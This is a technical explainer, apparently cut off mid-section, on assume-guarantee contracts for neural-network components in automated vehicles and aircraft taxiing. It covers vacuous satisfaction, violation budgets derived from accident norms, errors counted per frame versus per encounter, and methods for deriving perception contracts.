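# Assume-guarantee contracts for learned components in feedback loops, and how to check their environmental assumptions

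## Contracts, feedback loops and the two ways of checking them

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system. It pairs an assumption about the part's surroundings with a guarantee about the part's own behaviour, and the guarantee applies only while the assumption holds. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (Filippidis and Murray, 2015) gives the example of a fridge that can preserve food only if the plug supplies power without interruption. Preserving food is the fridge's guarantee, and uninterrupted power is its assumption, which someone other than the fridge maker has to meet.

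Engineers use contracts to divide up work. A requirement such as "the car does not hit pedestrians" concerns the whole vehicle, and nobody can test it on a camera or a brake alone, so the carmaker splits it into smaller requirements for separate teams or suppliers. Safety cases for automated driving (structured arguments, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe for a stated use in a stated environment) depend on this division. Some of the parts are now neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. They work inside a feedback loop, in which the driving software's actions change what its sensors measure a moment later, so an assumption that held in every recording may fail once the software is in control.

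### Components, traces and satisfaction

A component is a part of a system with defined inputs and outputs. Examples in a car are an object detector that works on camera images and the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. A component's environment is everything outside it that determines its inputs. For a component in a car, this includes the weather, other road users, the car's other components, and the effects of the component's own earlier outputs. A trace is the time-ordered record of a component's inputs and outputs in one run. Each entry in a planner's trace might hold the detected objects and current speed as inputs, and the requested steering and acceleration as outputs.

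The mathematics treats all of these as sets of traces. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, identify a component M with the set of traces it can produce. The assumption A is the set of traces on which the environment behaves as assumed, the guarantee G is the set of traces on which the component does what it should, and the contract is the pair (A, G). M satisfies the contract if every trace of M that lies in A also lies in G:

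M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A stands for all the traces outside A. In words, every behaviour of the component either meets the guarantee or occurs in a run where the assumption failed. A third way to write the condition, M ∩ A ∩ ¬G = ∅, suits a tester better. It describes the search for a single trace on which the assumption held and the guarantee did not, and one such trace refutes the claim.

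A component can make guarantees only about the outputs it controls, and it can only make assumptions about its inputs. A planner's contract that guaranteed no other car will cut in would be inconsistent in the 2007 report's terms, because the planner does not control the other cars.

These definitions apply to more than vehicles. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies them to software agents driven by a language model, where the component is the agent and its traces are its tool calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. A customer's refund request is a trigger inside the guarantee, not part of the assumption, and it creates an obligation during the run.

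### Vacuous satisfaction

Because of the term ¬A, a component satisfies its contract whenever the assumption fails, regardless of what the component does. This is called vacuous satisfaction. Suppose a braking component's contract assumes a dry road and guarantees that the car stops within 40 metres of a brake command given at 70 km/h. If the car slides on ice past the 40-metre mark and hits the vehicle in front, the trace lies outside A, so the component has still satisfied its contract. If no trace meets the assumption, every component satisfies the contract, including a brake that never engages.

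Because A is a set of whole traces, a trace outside A frees the component from its guarantee for the entire trace. A trip with a dry hour and one icy bend violates the assumption "the road is always dry", so the component satisfies the contract even if it misses a stop during the dry hour. Engineers can limit this problem by splitting the record into short traces, such as one for each braking event.

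The logic here is correct. Whoever let the car drive on ice is at fault, not the brake supplier. But the car still crashes, so a safety case for the vehicle needs evidence that both the implementation and the environment are valid. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines these separately: a valid implementation satisfies A ⇒ G ("if A then G"), and a valid environment satisfies A.

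The separation is easy to lose when claims are statistical, as they usually are for learned components. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems that contain such components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the total probability of the traces on which A ⇒ G holds, so vacuous traces, where A fails, count as successes. For example, a component might break its guarantee on 1 per cent of the traces where its assumption holds. If the assumption fails on a tenth of all traces, the probability of satisfaction is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.991. If it fails on half of them, the probability rises to 0.995, even though the component is no better and its guarantee now covers only half of the car's traces. To interpret this probability, a reader also needs to know how often the assumption held and how often the guarantee held when it did.

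### Refinement and composition

One contract can replace another if it refines it. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract C as a refinement of C′ if every component that implements C also implements C′, and every environment acceptable to C′ is also acceptable to C. Roughly, C assumes less and guarantees more. A brake that stops the car within 35 metres on dry or wet roads can replace the 40-metre, dry-road brake without the carmaker having to revisit the rest of the design. A brake that stops within 30 metres but only on new tyres cannot, because its contract adds an assumption that no other component is required to uphold.

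Composition yields the contract for two connected components. For contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the 2007 report by Benveniste and colleagues gives

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

after widening each guarantee to include the traces on which its own assumption fails. The guarantee is simple enough, since both components must do their part. The assumption looks odd, because it admits traces on which one of the components has broken its guarantee. Two correct components never produce those traces together, so admitting them costs nothing. What it buys is that A₁ and A₂ need to hold only on the traces that remain, where both guarantees hold, and there one component's guarantee may already secure the other's assumption. If a brake controller assumes correct traffic-light labels and a detector guarantees correct labels in daylight, the pair together need assume only daylight.

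The report's proof that composition is sound takes two lines. With the widened guarantees, satisfying the contracts means that M₁ lies inside G₁ and M₂ inside G₂, so any trace the two produce together lies inside both guarantees. Incer and colleagues stress that a company can therefore give contracts to separate suppliers and know in advance that the assembled parts will meet the top-level requirement. Circular cases, where each component assumes what the other guarantees, need more care, and Incer and colleagues' tool returns an error for them.

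### The loop

The signals in an automated car form a feedback loop. Cameras, radar and lidar measure the surroundings. Perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and actuators turn the wheels and press the brakes. The car moves, nearby drivers and pedestrians respond, and the sensors measure surroundings that the car has helped to change.

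Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, write a loop of this kind as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)).

Here x(k) is the state of the system at step k, u(k) is the control input, which the controller computes from the states up to that point, and w(k) is a random external disturbance. Writing out two steps gives x(2) = f(f(x(0), u(0), w(0)), u(1), w(1)). The controller therefore computes its third output, u(2), from a state that depends on its first, u(0). So the planner's environment includes the results of the planner's own earlier choices, wherever we draw the boundary around the planner.

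Some assumptions are unaffected by this. Rain, for example, belongs to w and falls whatever the planner does. Other assumptions depend on how the planner drives. Suppose a planner's contract assumes that the car ahead is always at least 20 metres away, and the planner drives 1 metre per second faster than that car when it has room. In the recordings, a human driver kept a steady 30 metres, so the assumption holds in every frame. With the planner in control, the gap shrinks by a metre each second and drops below 20 metres after ten seconds, even though the car ahead drives exactly as it did in the recording. The planner has made its own assumption false, so by the formula it no longer has to meet its guarantee.

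The 2007 report has a condition against the most extreme version of this. It calls a contract compatible only if, for every sequence of outputs the component could produce, some environment would satisfy the assumption. The gap assumption meets this condition because the car ahead could in principle speed up every time the planner closes in. Real drivers don't do that, but the condition requires only that the behaviour be logically possible, however unlikely it is in traffic.

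### Open-loop and closed-loop checks

An open-loop check runs the component on recorded or fixed inputs that its outputs cannot change. In the notation above, it takes the logged states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, computes the output u(k) for each, and compares it with what the contract requires. It never evaluates f, so if the planner requests hard acceleration at step 5, the gap at step 6 is still the one the human driver kept. In a closed-loop check, each output affects the next state, and therefore the component's later inputs, either through a simulator's model of f or on a real road.

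A check is closed-loop if the component's actions affect its later inputs, however realistic those inputs are. Footage of real pedestrians at a busy junction therefore gives an open-loop check, while a crude simulation with two rectangles for cars gives a closed-loop one. Adding fog to recorded images leaves the check open-loop because the component's actions do not affect the fog. Even a log of the planner's own driving supports only an open-loop check of the planner's next version, because the new version's choices cannot change the log. For a refund agent, replaying stored tool results is an open-loop check, and running the agent in a sandbox where a refund lowers the account balance is a closed-loop check.

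In the shrinking-gap example, the open-loop check finds no violation of the assumption, however many hours of recordings it uses. A closed-loop check reveals the problem in the eleventh second, provided that the simulated car ahead behaves roughly as real ones do. The weak point of checking in simulation is that the result is no more reliable than the model of how the surroundings respond.

### Where the method came from

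Contracts grew out of proofs about computer programs. Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, specified a program that runs and then stops by a precondition on its start and a postcondition on its end. This does not cover concurrent programs that interfere with one another, or control programs that never stop. Cliff Jones, in an Oxford thesis of June 1981 and in publications of 1983, added rely conditions, which state the interference a program has to tolerate, and guarantee conditions, which limit the interference it may cause. Computer scientists still extend his method, as in *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (2025). Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions. Amir Pnueli then expressed assume-guarantee pairs in temporal logic, a notation for "always"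 and "eventually" that, as Filippidis and Murray point out, needs no explicit time variable. Work on contracts for physical systems grew rapidly in the 2000s. Car and aircraft makers were assembling subsystems from many suppliers and finding mismatches late, and the 2007 report came out of SPEEDS, a European research project on that problem. A later monograph, *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018), attributes much of the practical value of contracts to requirement capture, because designers who use them have to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave implicit.

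### Why learned components are harder

Researchers began to write contracts for neural networks around 2018. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes an emergency braking system whose perception module is a neural network that classifies traffic lights. The braking system and the vehicle have an ordinary contract, under which the speed must reach zero within three seconds if the label is "red". A contract for the network is harder to write. Engineers build a brake controller from a written specification, but they train a classifier on labelled images, and nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels make a red light. Păsăreanu and her co-authors note that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of correctness for such components. It is also impossible to list the right answer for every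 image, since a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 values.

A network's errors also depend on the inputs it receives. A change too small to see can alter the label a network gives an image, and an overall error rate describes only the mix of inputs on which it was measured. The contract in the 2018 paper is therefore local. The method groups inputs with known labels into tight clusters, uses the centre and radius of each cluster to define a region, and uses a solver to try to prove that the network gives every point in the region the same label as the centre. The assumption is then that the input lies in this region, and the guarantee is the label. On a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, this produced 177 proven regions. In 125 of them the network gives no wrong advisories, and in the other 52 the proof rules out particular wrong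 advisories.

These proofs do not cover inputs outside the regions. The paper calls the evidence conditional and proposes guards that detect such inputs during operation and switch to a fail-safe action. How often a drone will leave the regions depends on the feedback loop, because the inputs to ACAS Xu include the system's previous advisory and the distance and angle to the other aircraft, which change with each turn the drone makes.

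## Breaking a vehicle safety requirement into component contracts

A carmaker has to start with a limit on how often the car may hit someone and derive a limit on how often each component may break its contract, whereas Păsăreanu and her co-authors start with a trained network and work out what they can prove about it. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj et al., 2022) derives such component limits for collisions with pedestrians. The car in the paper has a sensing component, a planner and an actuation component. Its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car may drive itself, consists of urban roads up to 70 km/h and highways up to 100 km/h.

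Engineers divide the requirement because testing the whole car throughout its operational design domain (ODD) would take an impractical amount of driving. Mistakes in a feedback loop also show up late. If the planner's path passes too close to someone at the kerb, the car can't brake in time if that person steps into the road, but nobody notices the mistake unless they do.

### The requirement and the four models

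The requirement, R1, is that there are no impacts with pedestrians. In temporal logic it reads □¬collision, "at every moment, no collision". Four models describe the planner, the ODD, the sensing and the actuation:

M1 (planner): ¬safe → a_req = a_min

M2 (ODD): v ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ v_p ≤ 10

M3 (sensing): (x_p ≤ range → x̂_p − x_p ≤ ε) ∧ (x_p ≥ x → x̂_p ≥ x)

M4 (actuation): a_min ≤ a_req ≤ a_max → a ≤ a_req + δ

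Here x, v and a are the car's position, speed and acceleration, and a_req is the acceleration the planner requests. For the pedestrian, x_p is the true position, x̂_p is the sensing component's estimate of it, and v_p is the sideways speed. The lowest acceleration, a_min, is negative and means full braking.

M1 requires full braking whenever the condition "safe" fails, which is roughly when some other choice could make it impossible to stop before the pedestrian. M2 limits how fast a pedestrian can move and rules out a car that rolls backwards. M4 lets the real acceleration exceed the requested acceleration by at most δ, so the car may brake slightly less than the planner requested.

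M3 limits the sensing error in one direction only. A detector violates it by placing a pedestrian more than ε too far away, which would make the car brake late, but not by placing one too near, as long as the estimate stays in front of the car. A detector that put every pedestrian right at the bumper would satisfy M3, and the car would never move, which R1 permits. When the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, x̂_p has no value and the formula can't be evaluated, so a tester has to count the miss as a violation.

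In contract terms, M2, M3 and M4 are the planner's assumptions, and R1 is what the closed loop guarantees if those assumptions hold and the planner meets its own guarantee. M4 is itself a contract, which assumes that the planner requests an acceleration within the car's limits and guarantees that the car follows the request to within δ.

### How the models imply R1

Krook and colleagues leave "safe" abstract and assume that a machine-checked proof exists. For a concrete safety controller, they cite *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022), which uses the proof tool KeYmaera X and a logic suited to continuous motion. A simplified case shows what such a proof has to do.

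Suppose that the planner makes a decision every T seconds, and that a pedestrian at a fixed point x_p along the road may step out at any time. By M4, full braking slows the car at a rate of at least b = |a_min| − δ, so from speed v it stops within v²/(2b). The proof has to show that the car always keeps at least this much room:

x_p − x ≥ v²/(2b).

Let "safe" mean that the estimated gap, less the sensing tolerance, leaves room for one more period at full acceleration followed by full braking:

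x̂_p − ε − x ≥ vT + ½(a_max + δ)T² + (v + (a_max + δ)T)²/(2b).

If "safe" holds, then by M3 the pedestrian's true position is no nearer than x̂_p − ε, so the car will still have room to stop one period later, whatever the planner requests now. If "safe" fails, M1 requires full braking. By M4 the car then slows at rate b or more, and its stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap. The car keeps enough room in both cases, so if it had enough room at the start, it never hits the pedestrian.

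The last condition is easy to overlook, since none of the four models contains it. The car must already have room to stop when a pedestrian first comes within sensor range, so the range must be long enough for the car's top speed. For a car at 70 km/h with T = 0.1 s, full braking of 8 m/s², maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and δ = 1 m/s², the right-hand side is about 30 metres, compared with about 26 metres with perfect actuation (δ = 0). If the brake supplier negotiates a tolerance of 1 m/s², the sensing team must provide the extra range.

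A car that followed this rule strictly would crawl past every occupied pavement, because the rule treats each pedestrian as if they were already in the lane. M2 limits the speed at which pedestrians are assumed to move, so the planner can be less cautious. Someone five metres from the car's path needs at least half a second to reach it if the limit is 10 m/s, and 2.5 seconds if it is 2 m/s. A lower limit lets the planner pass safely more often, but real pedestrians will also break the assumption more often.

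### From accident norms to a probability per encounter

No real component satisfies its model every time, so the carmaker needs to know how often a component may fail. Krook and colleagues begin with a quantitative risk norm, a minimum average time between accidents of a given severity. Warg (2020) describes the method in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of a Swedish research project on automated vehicles. Engineers decide how often incidents of each severity are acceptable, instead of analysing hazardous situations one by one. For pedestrians, Krook and colleagues grade severity by impact speed and base the norms on Swedish injury data and an estimate of total hours driven.

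The other ingredient is exposure, the average time between encounters. An encounter is one occurrence of the situation that the requirement concerns, in this case a pedestrian in the car's way. If encounters happen every E hours and a fraction p of them end in an impact, impacts happen every E/p hours. To keep that time at or above the norm N, the car needs

p ≤ E/N.

Krook and colleagues assume one encounter per 10,000 hours on urban roads where traffic drives at 70 km/h. Their norm allows at most one impact at 10 to 20 km/h per 1,000,000 hours, so the probability of such an impact in each encounter can be at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 1 per cent.

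An earlier paper by Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues used the same arithmetic in reverse, starting from a simulation of a finished braking system. In their example, a car driving at 60 km/h on such a road has an impact of 10 to 20 km/h in 5 per cent of encounters. That gives one such impact every 200,000 hours, five times as often as the norm allows, so the car has to drive more slowly. Krook and colleagues instead keep the speed and turn the 1 per cent into a requirement on components not yet built.

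The branch of the argument that they carry down to the components concerns impacts below 10 km/h. It also ends at 1 per cent, but by a different calculation, which uses a norm of 100,000 hours and an exposure of 1,000 hours, their figure for urban roads at 50 km/h.

An exposure of 1,000 hours implies a narrow definition of an encounter. A car in town passes people on the pavement all day, so the figure must refer only to people who get in its way. A sensing team that measures its violation rate over all visible pedestrians is using the wrong denominator, unless its detector works as well on someone who steps out from behind a van as it does on the rest.

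### Adding up the violations

A violation budget is the largest probability per encounter with which a component may break its contract. The proof justifies a simple way to set one. If M1 to M4 together rule out an impact, then every impact involves a violation of at least one of them, and so

P(impact) ≤ P(M1 fails) + P(M2 fails) + P(M3 fails) + P(M4 fails).

Krook and colleagues divide the 0.01 among sensing, planning and actuation. They call the shares arbitrary and require only that they add up to at most 0.01. A possible split is 0.006 for sensing, 0.001 for the planner and 0.003 for the brakes.

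The sum is an upper bound on the probability of a failure, whether or not the components fail independently. In 10,000 encounters with this split, sensing fails in about 60, the planner in 10 and the brakes in 30, so at most 100 encounters contain a failure. If heavy rain blinds the cameras and lengthens the stopping distance in the same encounters, the failures overlap and the total is lower. Assuming independence would lower the figure only from 0.01 to 0.00997. Engineers need that assumption only when they want to multiply probabilities, for example to claim that a camera and a radar rarely miss the same person.

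The three-way split leaves out M2. Krook and colleagues treat M2 as an assumption without evidence and note that someone must validate it for the roads where the car will drive. The sum should still include a term for M2. If 0.5 per cent of the pedestrians in encounters move faster than M2 allows, the bound on impacts rises to 0.015 even if every component stays within its budget.

### One budget for all severities

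This branch sets no limit on fast impacts beyond the 1 per cent it sets for slow ones. R1 forbids every impact, so a proof of R1 gives no information about how hard the car hits someone if R1 is violated. The table applies the formula E/N to all five norms. Its last column extends the braking example, with b = 7 m/s². If the car has planned its stop exactly and the pedestrian stands d metres nearer than the tolerance ε allowed for, the car hits the pedestrian at √(2bd).

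| Impact speed | Norm (hours) | Allowed per encounter, E = 1,000 h | Allowed per encounter, E = 10,000 h | Position error beyond ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 10 km/h | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | under 0.6 m |
| 10–20 km/h | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.6–2.2 m |
| 20–30 km/h | 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.2–5.0 m |
| 30–40 km/h | 100,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 5.0–8.8 m |
| over 40 km/h | 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | over 8.8 m |

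For 1,000 hours of exposure on a 50 km/h street, the norm allows a one-in-a-million probability of an impact above 40 km/h. If a car's components used up a budget of 0.01 and every violation led to such an impact, the car would have one every 100,000 hours instead of one every billion hours. Krook and colleagues write that analogous arguments hold for the other severities, but do not show them. Those arguments would all rest on the same R1 and the same four models, so the components would have to meet the strictest limit, 0.000001 in total.

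The looser budget is defensible only for violations that cannot lead to fast impacts. A sensing contract could therefore use the last column to set a separate budget for each size of error. Errors of half a metre beyond the tolerance could be fairly common, while errors above 8.8 metres would have to be extremely rare. A detector that misses the pedestrian completely belongs in the bottom row, and so do brakes that fail to engage.

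Driving more slowly helps too. On 30 km/h urban roads, Krook and colleagues assume one pedestrian encounter every 100 hours, ten times as many as on 50 km/h roads. But a car that stays just below 30 km/h cannot hit anyone at 40 km/h, so its strictest limit comes from the norm for 20 to 30 km/h, which gives 100/10,000,000, or 0.00001. Its total budget is therefore ten times larger than at 50 km/h, despite the more frequent encounters.

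### Errors per frame and errors per encounter

These budgets are set per encounter, while perception teams usually measure errors per camera frame. Converting between the two requires knowing how long errors last.

Suppose an encounter lasts five seconds, the detector processes ten frames per second, and 0.1 per cent of frames violate M3. If errors are independent across frames, 4.9 per cent of encounters (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) contain at least one. If the detector instead loses some pedestrians for the whole encounter and tracks the others perfectly, only 0.1 per cent of encounters contain an error, although the per-frame error rate is the same. The second detector meets a sensing budget of 0.006, and the first has about eight times the allowed rate. Yet the second is more dangerous, because a planner can recover from one bad frame a tenth of a second later but not from fifty in a row.

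So M3 measures the wrong thing if it is read as a condition on every frame. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* by considering when the car fails to brake at all. They model a car driving at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes appear. The car brakes once its estimated distance to an object falls below a threshold c, and it needs a shorter distance b to stop. The perception system produces k estimates between c and b, and the car hits the object only if all k are too long to trigger braking.

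The chance that all k estimates are wrong cannot exceed the chance that any particular one is wrong. This gives a bound that holds however strongly the errors depend on each other:

P(collision) ≤ the smallest of the k individual error probabilities.

In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, objects appear less than once per 100 km and an estimate is too long with probability below 0.001, which gives fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 collisions per kilometre, or one per 100,000 km. If three estimates had independent errors, the collision probability per object would be 0.001³, a million times lower. They assume independence only when they try to prove a car unsafe, because a car that misses its target even under this favourable assumption is unsafe. If the target lies between the two bounds, the car's safety remains undecided.

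The same additive reasoning applies to statistical confidence. If the bound on object frequency is wrong with probability at most α₁ and the bound on perception errors is wrong with probability at most α₂, then at least one is wrong with probability at most α₁ + α₂. Testers can therefore estimate object frequency from road statistics and perception errors from separate tests. They have to choose the test frames without using the detector's output, because sampling only frames in which it reported something nearby would leave out the misses they are looking for.

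The paper acknowledges that its example is deliberately simple. The road is empty, so false alarms do no harm. In traffic, a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

### A safety case for sequences of errors

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, make the duration of an error part of its definition. Their integration safety case for perception (ISCaP) is a template for the argument between a limit on crashes and the test results of a perception component. For each hazard, engineers describe a driving situation and a misperception pattern, meaning the sequences of perception errors that would cause dangerous behaviour in that situation. The crash probability for the hazard is then a product:

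P(situation) × P(pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both).

The factors in this product do not have to be independent, because the later ones are conditional on the earlier ones. The bound for the component is the sum of these products over all hazards, plus an allowance for unlisted hazards. This argument assumes that the rest of the car works as designed. Krook and colleagues instead give the planner and the brakes their own budgets.

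Salay and colleagues analyze the case of a stopped car ahead, using a lidar detector called PointPillars at ten frames per second. A tracker keeps each object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. They use physics and simulation to find that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. For such an interruption to occur, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during an approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

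On recordings from KITTI, a public collection of drives around Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Adding a margin for 99 per cent confidence raises these rates to 6.7 and 11.0 per cent. At these higher rates, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is 0.0000115 in ordinary scenes and 0.00206 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each type of scene is gives a bound of about 0.0001 per approach. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of it, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because the margin is wide when there are so few frames. Collecting more crowded frames may be the easiest way to lower the bound.

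The final figure in the case study, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, is a probability per frame. An hour of driving contains 36,000 frames, so the figure allows about one crash every 126 hours, which would not satisfy any norm in the table above. The real rate should be lower, because Salay and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, including a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every dangerous pattern.

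The calculation is optimistic in assuming that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues note that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector never recognises one in every thousand stopped cars. The miss rate per frame rises by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the margin of 1.5 points for ordinary scenes, but the chance of a dangerous pattern rises from about 0.0001 to 0.0011 per approach. Without any assumption about how misses depend on each other, the measurements prove very little. At a miss rate of 6.7 per cent, 55 frames contain 3.7 misses on average, and if misses come in batches of exactly 14, as many as 26 per cent of approaches could contain a dangerous pattern. Testers need to group recordings by encounter and measure how long the misses last, because the average miss rate per frame does not determine how often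 dangerous patterns occur.

M3 would be more useful if it worked like an ISCaP pattern, so that an encounter counted as a violation only when the position error exceeded ε for longer than, say, half a second. The planner would then have to leave room for shorter lapses, and it must not release the brakes because of a single clear frame. In the braking example, raising T from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds increases the required gap from about 30 to 46 metres. To account for severity, Salay and colleagues repeat the ISCaP argument for each severity level, with its own situations, patterns and limits. Fewer missed frames may be enough to cause a serious crash when another car approaches quickly.

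### Assumptions about other road users

Better perception data cannot justify M2, which concerns what pedestrians do. Carmakers have a common format for such assumptions in IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. In an overview of the final draft, IEEE (2022) sets out a small number of driving scenarios, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each scenario and each type of road user, the standard lists the quantities that a safety model has to bound. When a pedestrian crosses the car's path, these include speed, rate of change of heading and response time. When the car follows another vehicle, the assumption is that the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than some maximum:

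β_lon(t) ≤ β_max.

The overview gives these maxima only as symbols, so developers must choose the values. The values should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For braking, German regulation lets developers assume that vehicles in front decelerate at no more than 10 m/s².

The current edition is IEEE 2846-2022, which IEEE (2022) published on 22 April 2022 and lists as active. An amendment, 2846a, adds scenarios and road users. In May 2026 IEEE (2026) reported that the approved draft was on sale and the formal version would follow in the summer, but the standard's page still lists the amendment as an approved draft. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating values. IEEE's *WG* page, the working group's home page, places perception and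 prediction errors outside the scope of 2846. The standard therefore helps with M2 in the pedestrian example and leaves M3 to the carmaker. The standard does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

The studies listed in the working group's survey of road-user behaviour report average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for pedestrians on crosswalks, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one study, and a running maximum of 12.4 m/s. Krook and colleagues give no unit for the limit of 10 on pedestrian speed in M2. A limit of 10 m/s would cover everyone except top sprinters, but 10 km/h is only 2.8 m/s, so someone running across the road would break the assumption. How often that happens may also depend on the car, since people sometimes run because a car is coming towards them.

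## Writing the contract for a learned component

Krook and colleagues were able to write the sensing contract M3 by hand because their planner needs one number from the sensing component, the distance to the pedestrian, and overestimating it is the obvious danger. When a controller combines several outputs, it is hard to tell by inspection which errors matter. Engineers can either derive the contract from the rest of the system without considering the network, or measure the network's errors, fit a contract around them and check that the system tolerates errors of that size.

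### Working backwards from the system

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the network out. They analyse only the controller and the dynamics, a model of how the vehicle moves when it receives a command. The vehicle's true state determines what the camera sees, and the network's estimate of that state determines what the controller does. The analysis computes the weakest assumption about the estimates that keeps the vehicle safe. If M is the controller together with the dynamics, and P is the safety property, the weakest assumption A_w satisfies, for every possible perception component N,

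M and N together satisfy P if and only if N satisfies A_w.

A_w therefore excludes every unsafe network and no safe one. It is an assumption in the controller's contract and a guarantee in the network's.

Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and the controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The analysis divides the distance into three bands (left, centre, right) and the angle into three (pointing left, straight, right), which gives nine possible estimates.

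With perfect estimates, the model never reaches an unsafe state, so any danger must come from perception. Păsăreanu and colleagues then let the estimates take any value at any step and apply this algorithm:

1. Add an error state, which the aircraft enters when it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Hide every event except the true states and the estimates.
2. Propagate the error backwards. If the model can move from some state to the error state without a new estimate, that state also counts as an error, because the network has no further chance to prevent it. This step passes back through updates of the true state, since the network can read them but cannot block them.
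3. Determinise the model. One sequence of events may lead to several different states. The algorithm merges these into a single state and treats it as an error if any of them is one, so it allows a sequence only if the sequence is safe in every case.
4. Send any sequence that the controller and dynamics can never produce to an extra state in which everything is allowed.
5. Delete the error state and all transitions into it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

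Suppose the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would take it past 35 degrees, so only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: "right band, pointing right", "right band, straight" and "centre band, pointing right". The contract requires the estimate to be one of these three. The last two are wrong but produce the same command as the correct one. If the aircraft is in the right band and pointing straight, it can safely turn left or go straight, so six of the nine estimates are acceptable.

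Păsăreanu and colleagues extract a rule of this kind for each true state and prove that any network that meets all the rules also satisfies A_w. Testers can check the rules on individual labelled images, so they don't need image sequences. An industrial partner already uses the rules to work out requirements for the network.

An aircraft's true state is not available in service, so the paper also computes an assumption about the estimates alone, which can serve as a runtime monitor. Hiding the true state usually makes the assumption stricter, and sometimes no output sequence satisfies it. The assumption gets no stricter in the TaxiNet model, where the aircraft starts from a known position and there is no wind, so its position can be computed from the commands. The seven states of the assumption match the seven positions the aircraft can reach. If the model included drift, step 3 would merge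 positions and the assumption would forbid more output sequences.

The computation does not depend on the size of the network. With 101 distance bands, and so 303 possible estimates, the controller and dynamics have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The calculation took 82 seconds on a MacBook Air.

TaxiNet does not meet the contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured its errors on 11,108 images. For an aircraft in the right-hand band and pointing right, one version of the network chooses the correct distance band 60 per cent of the time and the correct angle band 52 per cent of the time. Their model treats the two errors as independent, so the network gives the exact answer in 31 per cent of cases and one of the three acceptable answers in 74 per cent. About one estimate in four therefore still violates the contract. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight,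 has about an 8 per cent chance of a violation within two images. Over a longer taxi, the probability approaches 1 for both versions of the network that they tested, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

This is partly because the model is coarse. Păsăreanu's slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give mean errors of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. The bands are about 5 metres and 23 degrees wide, so a modest error near a boundary counts as a wrong band. The model also moves the aircraft by a whole band after one wrong turn, whereas a real aircraft would drift gradually while the network processed more images.

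### Perception contracts

A perception contract starts from the errors the network actually makes. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a map M from each true state x to a set M(x) of allowed estimates. M must meet two conditions. Conformance requires that the perception component's real output lies in M(x) for every state in a stated region and every lighting or weather condition in a stated range. Correctness requires that the system stays safe whichever values in M(x) perception returns.

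Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state both conditions over an invariant set R, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Write h(x, e) for the perception output in state x and condition e, g for the controller and f for the dynamics. Then, for every x in R,

- conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every condition e in the stated range;
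- correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every y ∈ M(x).

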